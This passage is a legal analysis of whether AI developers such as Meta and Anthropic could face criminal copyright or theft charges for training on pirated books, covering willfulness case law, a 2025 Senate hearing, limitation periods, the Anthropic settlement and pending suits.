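Section 506 of the Copyright Act (U.S. Code, *Criminal offenses*) makes it a crime to willfully infringe a copyright in any of three ways. Section 2319 of the federal criminal code (U.S. Code, *Criminal infringement of a copyright*, 2018) sets the prison terms.

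| Willful infringement | Minimum for a felony | Longest prison term for a first felony |
|---|---|---|
| For commercial advantage or private financial gain | 10 copies in 180 days, worth more than $2,500 at retail | 5 years |
| For any motive, if the copies made in 180 days are worth more than $1,000 | 10 copies, worth $2,500 or more | 3 years |
| Putting an unreleased work on a public computer network | None | 3 years, or 5 if done for gain |

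Non-felony offences in the first two rows carry up to one year in prison. The third row covers software, music and films but not books, so it wouldn't protect an unpublished novel.

A developer that downloads books to build a product it sells fits the first row. The felony threshold would be easy to meet. *Testimony of Maxwell V. Pritt* (2025) puts Meta's first download from Library Genesis at 2.2 million books. Even at a dollar a book, that is 880 times the $2,500 minimum.

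A company can't go to prison, though its employees can. Under the general federal sentencing law, a company convicted of a felony usually faces a fine per offence of up to $500,000, twice its gain, or twice its victims' loss, whichever is greatest. A court can also order the forfeiture of property that came from the crime. Nobody has tested whether that property could include a model's weights.

Section 2319 is in a chapter of the criminal code called "Stolen Property", as PolicyRisk's *Criminal infringement of a copyright* shows. The same chapter contains the law that the government used against Paul Dowling over his Elvis records. Campaigners could fairly cite this placement as a sign that Congress saw infringement as related to theft. But the chapter's title doesn't make infringement theft. The section refers only to infringing a copyright, and a jury decides whether the prosecutor has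 proved the elements of that offence.

Fair use applies in a criminal case as it does in a civil one. Section 2319 defines the owner's rights "as limited by" the sections of the Copyright Act that include fair use, so copying that is fair use can't be a crime. If other judges adopt Vince Chhabria's view that downloading pirated books to train a model can be fair use, prosecutors will have little left to charge except uploading. If they follow William Alsup, who refused to excuse Anthropic's pirated library, prosecutors would still have to prove willfulness.

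### Willfulness

Under section 506, evidence of copying or distribution "by itself" isn't enough to prove willful infringement. The section doesn't define "willful", and for decades courts disagreed about whether a defendant had to know that the copying was illegal or only had to intend to copy.

Dennis Moran, an Omaha police officer, owned a small video rental shop. In April 1989 the FBI seized tapes there that included unauthorised copies of *Crocodile Dundee II* and *Mystic Pizza*. Moran had bought a legitimate tape for every copy. He rented out the copy and kept the original so that customers couldn't damage or steal it, a practice he called "insuring". He told the agents at once that he thought this was legal.

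The government argued that Moran was guilty because he had meant to copy the films. Kopf (1991), in *United States v. Moran*, rejected that argument and acquitted him. He relied on *Cheek v. United States*, a tax case that the Supreme Court had decided a month earlier. John Cheek had stopped filing tax returns and said he believed that wages were not income. The justices held that willfulness in a tax crime means the "voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty". A sincere belief that the law allows the conduct defeats the charge, even if the belief is unreasonable. Kopf applied the same rule to copyright. He added that the more unreasonable a belief is, the more likely a jury is to conclude that the defendant didn't hold it.

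Kopf was a magistrate judge in Nebraska trying a misdemeanour, so his decision binds no other court. But in *United States v. Liu* (2013), the federal appeals court that covers California adopted the same definition of willfulness. The court threw out the convictions of a man whose company had copied music and film discs, because the trial judge hadn't told the jury that it could convict only if he knew he was breaking the law. That ruling would govern a trial in San Francisco or Silicon Valley, where most of the large AI developers are based.

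*Cheek* also limits the defence. Cheek argued that the income tax was unconstitutional, and the Court held that this belief was no defence, because a person who thinks a law is invalid knows what it requires. So an engineer may have a good defence if they believe that copyright law already permits training on pirated books, but not if they only believe that it should.

Developers have real support for that second belief, since Chhabria accepted much of it in 2025. His ruling came after the downloads, so it can't show what anyone believed at the time, but it makes the belief harder to dismiss as a pretence. A company that told its lawyers the facts and followed their advice would be in a stronger position still.

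### The Senate hearing

On 16 July 2025, three weeks after Alsup and Chhabria ruled, the Senate's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism held a hearing on whether AI companies had become too big to prosecute. The transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2026). None of the five witnesses represented an AI company.

Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs the subcommittee, said the hearing was about "the largest intellectual property theft in American history". He said AI companies had taken "every book and every article ever written", which is an exaggeration, and called Meta's behaviour criminal. He also said federal agents regularly prosecute individuals for the same kind of file sharing. That is misleading, because the best-known cases against ordinary file sharers were civil suits by record companies, and prosecutors have mostly pursued people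 who ran pirate services or supplied them.

Maxwell Pritt gave most of the evidence. He represents authors suing Meta, so he had chosen the documents to help his clients, but many of them are Meta's own. They describe the following sequence:

- In October 2022 Meta's AI staff asked the company's lawyers to approve downloading Library Genesis for "pure exploration work", and the lawyers agreed.
- In April 2023, after discussions of licensing budgets as high as $200 million, twice the figure in Chhabria's order, executives told the licensing team to stop.
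- In May employees downloaded from Library Genesis again and compared it with publishers' catalogues to see whether Meta needed licences at all.
- Meta's memo on the decision to train on the collection, which had gone up to Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a dataset we know to be pirated".
- Between April and July 2024 Meta downloaded more than 134 terabytes through Anna's Archive and uploaded more than 40 terabytes to other users.

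Some employees had been uneasy. One wrote that using pirated material "should be beyond our ethical threshold", and another wrote that the problem was "the piracy (and us knowing and being accomplices)". A third shared a web page about the chances of being arrested for using torrents, files shared through BitTorrent. Engineers ran the downloads on rented Amazon servers so that nobody could trace the uploading to Meta.

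Bhamati Viswanathan, a professor at New England Law School in Boston, argued that this met the definition of the crime. Meta plainly acted for commercial gain, she said, and the documents showed that it knew the downloads were illegal. But she described willfulness as knowing that the conduct is "wrong", and *Liu* requires more than that. The remark about an ethical threshold shows that an employee thought the downloads were wrong, but the one about accomplices is better evidence that somebody thought they were illegal.

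Viswanathan compared the developers to a drag racer who buys a stolen car. The comparison holds only if a pirated e-book is stolen goods, which is very hard to show in federal court under *Dowling*.

Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, asked about the state of mind that criminal infringement requires. Pritt left the question to the professors and said only that the documents showed willfulness "in the civil copyright context".

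Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University who runs the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, answered that a prosecutor must prove the defendant knew this particular copying was illegal. When Meta downloaded the pirated books, no court had ruled on whether doing so for such a transformative purpose was unlawful. Lee also pointed out that Chhabria had seen the engineers' messages and some of the legal advice. Chhabria had refused the authors' request for more of that advice under the crime-fraud exception, which removes confidentiality when a client uses a lawyer to commit a crime or fraud. Lee admitted that he didn't know all the judge's reasons.

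In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Lee (2025) argued that fair use doesn't depend on starting with a lawful copy. Congress wrote that condition into other exceptions in the Copyright Act but left it out of section 107. In the case about *The Nation* and Gerald Ford's memoirs, the Supreme Court weighed the use of a purloined manuscript but didn't treat it as automatically ruling out fair use. Pritt replied that fair use presupposes good faith. The Court has said that too, but in 2021 it was sceptical that bad faith matters.

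Lee advised Congress to wait. With 44 copyright suits pending against AI companies, he thought judges should settle the hard questions before anyone changed the law. Hawley asked how the country could benefit from violating its own citizens' rights. That is a fair challenge to Lee's other argument, that the United States has to stay ahead of China in AI, but it doesn't answer his point about willfulness. Prosecutors can't convict people of knowingly breaking a rule if they honestly believed it didn't apply to them.

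A jury would still have much to consider in the Meta documents. Moran cooperated with the FBI and earned less from his shop than he could have by copying freely. Meta had expert lawyers, hid what it was doing, and avoided the cost of licences. But people also hide things that they think are lawful but embarrassing. The memo about Zuckerberg's approval, for example, justified secrecy on the ground that press coverage might weaken Meta's position with regulators.

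A company is generally guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits it on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. A prosecutor would therefore look for someone who took part in the copying and knew it was illegal. The evidence of that knowledge may come from employees who objected to the copying and took no part in it.

The uploads look like the better basis for a charge. Sending books to strangers does nothing to train a model, and even Lee said that this part of Meta's conduct "may well be infringement and not fair use". According to Pritt, Meta could have changed its software's settings to prevent all uploading but did not, presumably because that would have slowed its downloads. However, the engineer's script for stopping uploads after each download suggests that Meta wanted to limit them, but also that somebody knew they were a problem.

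Durbin quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company could have bought its books but "preferred to steal them". Those were Judge Alsup's words. An admission of stealing by Amodei would be powerful evidence of willfulness, but a judge's description of the conduct years later is not evidence of what Amodei thought.

The thriller writer David Baldacci made the moral complaint. After his son asked ChatGPT for a plot in his style, Baldacci said it felt as if someone had "backed up a truck to my imagination" and taken everything. Copyright may not protect much of what he described, such as plot lines and twists, in which case section 506 would not cover it. He also guessed that AI companies would unleash "a tsunami of lawsuits" if he took their source code. Taking AI companies' secrets can also lead to criminal charges. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding,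 a former Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI trade secrets.

Hawley ended by saying that if Meta's conduct wasn't infringement, Congress had to change the law. Days later he and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would rely on private lawsuits instead of prosecutors, letting people sue developers for training on their copyrighted works without consent.

### Prosecutions over copied works

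The government has brought serious charges against people who copied far less than Meta or Anthropic did, but the charges have often had little to do with copyright.

David LaMacchia was a 21-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he set up an electronic bulletin board where people could exchange commercial software and games. Prosecutors said the board cost copyright owners more than a million dollars. They couldn't charge him with criminal infringement because in 1994 the offence required commercial advantage or private financial gain, and LaMacchia had made no money. Instead, they charged him with conspiring to commit wire fraud, which is fraud carried out through electronic communications.

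Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the case. He followed *Dowling* in holding that Congress had chosen which infringements to punish and that prosecutors couldn't use a general fraud law to punish the rest. He thought the government's theory would also criminalize copying a single program for home use. Stearns disapproved of LaMacchia's conduct and suggested that Congress might want to make it a crime.

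Congress did so in the No Electronic Theft Act of 1997, which added the second row of the table above. The Act also widened the definition of financial gain to include receiving other copyrighted works, so people who swap pirated files can qualify even if no money changes hands. The gap would not have protected an AI company, which copies for commercial advantage. *LaMacchia* matters more as a limit on fraud charges, which prosecutors might prefer because they don't require proof of willful infringement. Prosecutors would need to show that a developer had deceived someone, not just that it had copied.

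Critics of the AI companies most often compare them to Aaron Swartz, a programmer who campaigned for open access to research. In late 2010 and early 2011 he used MIT's network to download about 4.8 million articles from JSTOR, a subscription archive of academic journals. When MIT and JSTOR blocked his computer, he changed its identifying details, and he eventually hid a laptop in a wiring closet.

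Prosecutors charged Swartz in 2011 with wire fraud and three offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. A second indictment in 2012 raised the total to 13 counts, none for copyright infringement. Carmen Ortiz, the federal prosecutor in Massachusetts, nonetheless described the case as theft, saying "Stealing is stealing whether you use a computer command or a crowbar". Swartz killed himself in January 2013, before his trial, and the government dropped the charges.

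The charges against Swartz depended on how he got into the network, whereas a shadow library lets anyone in. The hacking law protects whoever controls the computer, so Meta did less to violate it than Swartz did, even though JSTOR had a right to supply its articles and Library Genesis had no right to supply its books. People understandably still compare the treatment of the two, because Swartz faced a possible sentence of decades in prison for downloading articles that he never published.

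The closest comparison among copyright cases is the prosecution of Anton Napolsky and Valeriia Ermakova, two Russians accused of running Z-Library, one of the largest shadow libraries. American prosecutors charged them with criminal copyright infringement, wire fraud and money laundering. Police in Argentina arrested them in November 2022, and they later escaped.

According to Pritt, Meta's engineers had confirmed that Anna's Archive contained nearly all of Z-Library. The government was therefore pursuing two people for distributing a collection that Meta, one of America's richest companies, later downloaded. Hawley's complaint is most convincing here. But running a pirate library is different from using one, and the two defendants would have had trouble arguing that a public site giving away whole books was fair use.

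Using a shadow library can also help it survive. Pritt quoted a boast by Anna's Archive that shadow libraries were dying until AI arrived and that nearly every major developer had contacted the site. Chhabria had said that such evidence could count against a developer. But the site was promoting itself, and a court would want better proof.

### When the time limit expires

A criminal case under the Copyright Act must begin within five years of the offence, according to the U.S. Code's *Limitations on actions* (2024). In 1997, Congress raised the limit from three years. The dates below for Anthropic and Meta come from evidence in the authors' lawsuits, but the OpenAI date is only an allegation.

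| Download | Date | Deadline for charges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Library Genesis | 2018 | Passed in 2023 |
| Anthropic, Books3 | January or February 2021 | Passed in early 2026 |
| Anthropic, Library Genesis | June 2021 | Passed in June 2026 |
| Anthropic, Pirate Library Mirror | July 2022 | July 2027 |
| Meta, Library Genesis | October 2022 | October 2027 |
| Meta, Library Genesis again | May 2023 | May 2028 |
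| Meta, Anna's Archive | April to July 2024 | April to July 2029 |

Chhabria's order dates Meta's first download to October 2022, but Pritt describes that month as when staff asked for approval, so the deadline may fall slightly later.

It is already too late to charge Anthropic with downloading at least five million of its seven million pirated books, because the limit is five years. Each new copy is a new infringement with its own five-year limit, so a prosecutor could try to charge a developer for copying the same files again in 2024. But most later copies were made for training, which both California judges found to be fair use. Prosecutors would also have longer to bring a conspiracy charge, because the limit runs from the last act to further the plan.

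### The administration's position

President Trump took the developers' side a week after Hawley's hearing. In a speech on 23 July 2025 to launch his AI plan, he said AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book their systems learned from. The plan didn't deal with copyright.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) says the administration believes that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws". According to Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, it was the first official publication to take that position. The framework acknowledges that there are opposing arguments, and says that courts should decide the question and Congress should not interfere.

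Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had just proposed the opposite in a draft bill that would declare that unauthorised copying for AI training isn't fair use (Complete Music Update, 2026). If it passed, developers could hardly claim to believe that any later copying of this kind was lawful. The bill couldn't support charges over earlier downloads that were fair use at the time, because the Constitution bars Congress from making conduct criminal retroactively.

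On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a brief that the government may submit in other people's lawsuits, in the New York litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. It urged Judge Sidney Stein to hold that training is fair use, calling training highly transformative and Chhabria's theory of market dilution "deeply flawed" (Albanese 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). It also argued that compulsory licensing would leave the field to the few companies rich enough to pay, and would put American developers behind foreign rivals that don't consistently respect American copyrights.

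In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag (2026) agrees with most of the filing, which follows his long-standing argument about nonexpressive use. He calls it a huge victory for OpenAI but notes that Stein is free to ignore it. Publishers found the filing less persuasive. Ziff Davis's chief executive, Vivek Shah, called the argument muddled because the department says licensing is cumbersome but takes no position on whether it is feasible.

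The filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, and no career antitrust lawyers signed it, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*. In November seven House Democrats prepared a letter asking Attorney General Todd Blanche which outside companies had contributed to the filing. Fischer (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that they also asked why the department had intervened after the White House had said that courts should decide. The failure to consult the government's own copyright experts is harder to defend than the intervention, since a brief leaves the decision with the judge.

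The filing concerns a civil case and gives no one immunity from prosecution. But after calling training highly transformative in one federal court, the department would struggle to persuade a jury in another that a developer couldn't honestly have believed the same. It could more easily bring a charge over uploading, which isn't training. The department also has little reason to look for such a case while the White House treats the success of American AI companies as a national priority.

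No AI developer is publicly known to have faced a federal criminal charge or investigation over its training data. Grand juries work in secret, so an undisclosed investigation is possible, though the government's public position makes one unlikely.

A later administration could take a different view, but the next president doesn't take office until 20 January 2029. By then the time limit for charges will have expired on every download in the table except Meta's from Anna's Archive, and prosecutors would have three to six months left to charge those.

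## Why no court has decided the theft claim

American judges have answered several copyright questions about AI training, but none has ruled on whether the training is theft. The table shows how far each claim had progressed by early December 2026.

| Legal question | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Does training infringe copyright if no defence applies? | Decided on appeal, for a legal search engine only | Ross infringed Thomson Reuters' headnotes; no court has held that training a chatbot infringed |
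| Is training fair use? | Decided on appeal for the search engine, and by trial courts for chatbots | Not fair for Ross; fair for Anthropic and Meta |
| Does downloading pirated books infringe? | Decided by trial courts, which disagree | Yes for Anthropic's library; no for Meta's downloads, because they served fair training |
| Is it larceny? | Dismissed without a ruling | Consumers' 2023 suits against OpenAI and Google; no prosecutor has brought the charge |
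| Is it conversion? | Dismissed without a ruling | The same 2023 suit against OpenAI |
| Is it criminal copyright infringement? | Never brought | No public charge against any developer |

Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the Ross decision as the first from an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross has until 28 December to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, or longer if it has sought a rehearing or gets an extension.

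### What a theft claim would add

Money explains much of the gap. A writer who wins an infringement suit can get statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 a work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, without proving any loss. Under section 496(c) of California's Penal Code, the stolen-property law that the 2023 plaintiffs used, she would get three times her loss, but she would have to prove it. If she lost the price of a $20 paperback, she would get $60 and her legal fees. To match $150,000, she would have to prove a $50,000 loss on one book.

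A theft claim also lets the developer argue that federal copyright law displaces it, a dispute that takes months to resolve even if the writer wins it. In Texas, a writer who loses a civil theft claim may have to pay the developer's legal fees. A lawyer whose client has a registered copyright therefore has little reason to add theft to the complaint.

But many writers can't get statutory damages, which the Copyright Act generally allows only for works registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Newspapers and large publishers register routinely, but bloggers, forum posters and many self-published novelists don't. Without timely registration, they can recover only their actual losses and the infringer's profits from their work. For one blog post, that would be close to nothing, so triple damages and legal fees could be an improvement for these writers.

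Money alone doesn't explain why these plaintiffs are no longer suing for theft. Some did in 2023, but the Google plaintiffs later dropped their larceny claim, presumably because their lawyers thought it was weak as well as unlikely to bring in much money.

### The Anthropic settlement

The case that came closest to a trial over pirated books was settled. Judge Alsup had ruled that Anthropic's pirated library was not fair use, and a jury was due to decide in December 2025 how much Anthropic owed Andrea Bartz and her fellow authors. Anthropic instead agreed to pay $1.5 billion, which Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls the largest known settlement of an American copyright case.

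Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín took over the case when Alsup retired, and she gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. She had earlier dismissed the larceny suit against Google. According to AP (2026), the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them.

Statutory damages explain why both sides settled. A jury would have had to award at least $750 a book, or about $360 million for the books covered by the settlement, and could have awarded up to about $72 billion. Reuters's estimate of hundreds of billions in potential damages would require counting many more of the seven million pirated copies. The authors got roughly four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. They also avoided the risk that an appeals court would side with Judge Chhabria, who thought downloading pirated books to train a model could be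 fair use.

In return, the authors gave up their claims over how Anthropic acquired, kept and trained on the listed books up to 25 August 2025. They kept any claims over what its chatbot, Claude, writes. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and got no licence for future training. Because the authors gave up claims over this conduct under any legal label, a class member very probably couldn't now sue Anthropic for theft over the same downloads, though the settlement doesn't bind prosecutors.

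The settlement also means that no appeals court will review Alsup's rulings in this case. A trial judge's ruling binds no other judge, not even one in the same courthouse, so Aparna Sridhar, Anthropic's deputy general counsel, went too far in telling Reuters that his ruling on training "remains the law today".

Some authors stayed in the class but objected that the deal was too small, paid the lawyers too much or wrongly excluded some copyright owners. Martínez-Olguín rejected the complaint about size because she thought the objectors ignored how risky a trial would be. But she awarded the lawyers just over $101 million of the $187.5 million they had requested. The exclusions matter more for the theft claim. Only books with a standard identifying number and a timely registration qualified, so many owners of pirated books got no money but kept their legal claims.

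Other authors opted out of the class, giving up the payment to keep the right to sue. John Carreyrou and his fellow plaintiffs did so mainly because they thought $3,000 a book was far too little. A 2% chance of winning $150,000 is worth the same as the settlement on average, but a lawsuit costs money, and a jury that finds infringement can award as little as $750. Suing makes more sense for a group of authors who share lawyers than for a novelist with one book. The opt-out suits were still pending when Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement, and they could lead to the jury trial over pirated books that *Bartz* never had. But even a jury that accepted everything in the Carreyrou group's infringement complaint wouldn't decide whether Anthropic had committed theft.

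### Prosecutors

Writers can't get a ruling on theft by asking for a criminal case, because American prosecutors decide whom to charge and courts won't order them to charge anyone. A prosecutor who brought charges over AI training would have to prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt while judges still disagree about whether the training is lawful. A loss would probably make later charges harder to bring.

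The federal government's position still allows the Justice Department to charge a developer over how it obtained books. The government's September 2026 brief in the New York litigation, which The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reproduces, separates collecting data, training on it and producing output, and says that each stage "may present distinct questions of copyright law". The brief addresses only training, and Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ Chimes in on Fair Use and AI* points out that it avoids the question of whether training on pirated copies is fair use. The department remains unlikely to look hard for a case to bring while the White House backs the developers.

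### Cases still pending

Edward Lee counted 44 American copyright suits against AI companies in July 2025. A year later, the tally on his blog, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, had reached 128 (*Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies*, 2026).

The most important litigation is against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. Judge Stein is hearing about a dozen cases, including those brought by the Authors Guild and the New York Times. In October 2025 he refused to strike the authors' claims that OpenAI downloaded books from pirate sites, according to Law360. In September 2026 both sides asked him to decide fair use without a trial. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported on 24 November that the written arguments were complete and that Stein would schedule a hearing.

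Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. The filmmaker Ken Burns and the economist Joseph Stiglitz joined briefs for the plaintiffs. The American Library Association and the Electronic Frontier Foundation backed OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI had already published excerpts from 20 briefs that it said supported fair use. One of them, by Matthew Sag, formally supports neither party, according to Hendrix. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told Stein that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably wasn't.

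The government's brief describes how Joan Didion, as a teenager, typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It argues that, under Chhabria's reasoning about market harm, she would have owed Hemingway something every time she published. The comparison is unfair to Chhabria, who was worried about a machine that can fill a whole market with books, which Didion could not do. It is a better answer to the view that copying a text to learn from it is theft in itself.

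The sums at stake in New York are far larger than in *Bartz*. Rijo reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Damages would come to $8.1 billion at the statutory minimum of $750 per work, and about $1.6 trillion at the maximum. The real figure would probably be much lower, because the Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. OpenAI and Microsoft can argue that a whole newspaper issue should earn a single award. Even so, sums this large give the companies a strong reason to settle if Stein rules against them, and a settlement could again come before any appeal.

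No outcome in the New York litigation would decide the theft claim. A win for the developers would all but rule it out, and a loss would give the writers even less reason to bring it.

Meta faces two disputes. University of Utah law professor Contreras (2026) noted in July that Chhabria's fair use ruling had not gone to an early appeal and that a trial was scheduled on the remaining issues. The main issue is whether Meta illegally distributed books when its software uploaded pieces of them to strangers. That trial could produce the first verdict on file sharing by an AI developer, though uploading books looks much more like ordinary piracy than training does. Contreras also lists a newer suit against Meta by publishers and authors, who can try to supply the evidence of market harm that Chhabria found missing in the first case.

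Music publishers are also suing Anthropic. Concord's case over song lyrics was due for a hearing on fair use on 15 July 2026, and in March ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) described it as the only case that could reasonably be expected to produce a ruling that year. Contreras's list of fair use decisions, dated 30 July, doesn't include a ruling in the case. Sony and Warner Chappell have also sued Anthropic, and their case doesn't appear to have produced a fair use ruling either. The Munich case suggests that music publishers should find it easier than novelists to show that a model retains their words, which would help anyone who argued that the developer took something.

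None of these suits appears to include a claim for theft, larceny or conversion, though some complaints call the conduct "theft".

### Criminal complaints abroad

No criminal court in another country appears to have heard a case over training on text. The rulings in Munich and London came from civil suits. The nearest foreign example is a criminal complaint that the privacy group noyb filed in Austria in October 2025 against Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition service from photographs scraped from the web. That complaint relies on data-protection law, so it would not help a novelist whose books were used for training.

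England may be the most likely place for a criminal case over text, because people there can bring private prosecutions, although the Director of Public Prosecutions can take one over and stop it. For an English author, conspiracy to defraud would be a better charge than theft. In *Scott v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1974), the defendant had paid cinema employees to lend him films, which he copied to sell and then returned. Theft fitted badly because the cinemas got their films back. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for conspiracy to defraud the copyright owners, and held that the offence doesn't require deceiving anyone. In 2012 an anti-piracy body brought a private prosecution for the same offence against Anton Vickerman, who ran a website linking to pirated films, and a judge sent him to prison for four years.

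English law also has no general fair use defence, and its exception for analysing text covers only non-commercial research. Executives who agreed in London to download pirated books there for a commercial model would therefore be at real risk of conviction. However, most of the known downloading happened in the United States. A private prosecutor would struggle to show that the conduct took place in the UK, the same difficulty that made Getty drop its claim over training, and would have to meet a much higher standard of proof than Getty did.

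### A case that would test the claim

A court is most likely to reach the question if the plaintiff has no better claim. Suppose the Messina novel's author didn't register her copyright in time to get statutory damages and was never part of the Anthropic class. She sues a developer in California under section 496(c). She doesn't need a prosecutor, and she only has to show that her claim is more likely true than not.

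A novelist's lawsuit could test whether training is theft if the developer bought her paperback, scanned it, trained a model on it and kept the weights. If the developer had instead downloaded the book from a shadow library, a judge could rule on the download without addressing the training. Her copyright page should refuse permission for AI training, so that the developer can't say it assumed she agreed. She also needs a test like the one Cooper and colleagues ran on *Harry Potter*, to show that the model holds nearly all of her novel. Otherwise she can't point to anything of hers that the developer took by training.

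She could then make a respectable argument that her copyright is property and that the developer had the intent theft requires. California's Penal Code defines personal property to include "things in action", which plausibly covers a copyright. The state's Supreme Court held in *People v. Avery* (2002) that a thief need not intend to keep the property permanently if he means to take it for so long that the owner loses a major part of its value. She would say that the developer built a product to replace books like hers, knowing that her book would lose much of its value.

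Deprivation is the weakest part of the novelist's case. In *Avery* the owner loses value because someone else has the property. The novelist still has her book and her copyright, and any value she has lost is due to competition from new books. The developer would also have had no wish for her book to stop selling, since its sales don't affect the model.

A judge would probably never reach the theft question. The developer would try to move the case to federal court and have it dismissed under section 301. *Crow* and *Perry* both support dismissal, though neither binds a court in California. The ruling would come within months, before the developer had handed over any documents, and the judge could accept every fact the plaintiff alleged without deciding whether training is theft. Even if the claim survived, a finding of fair use could end it, and Judge Alsup has already found it fair to scan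 and train on books that the developer bought.

An author's theft claim would be stronger if a burglar had stolen a drive holding her unpublished manuscript from her publisher's office and put the file in a shadow library, and the developer had downloaded it knowing where it came from. Because someone stole a physical object, her claim would concern more than copying and would be more likely to survive section 301. She would still have to persuade the court that a downloaded copy counts as the stolen manuscript, a question Blackmun left open in *Dowling*. If she won, the court would have held that the developer received stolen property when it downloaded the file, whether or not it trained a model on the file.
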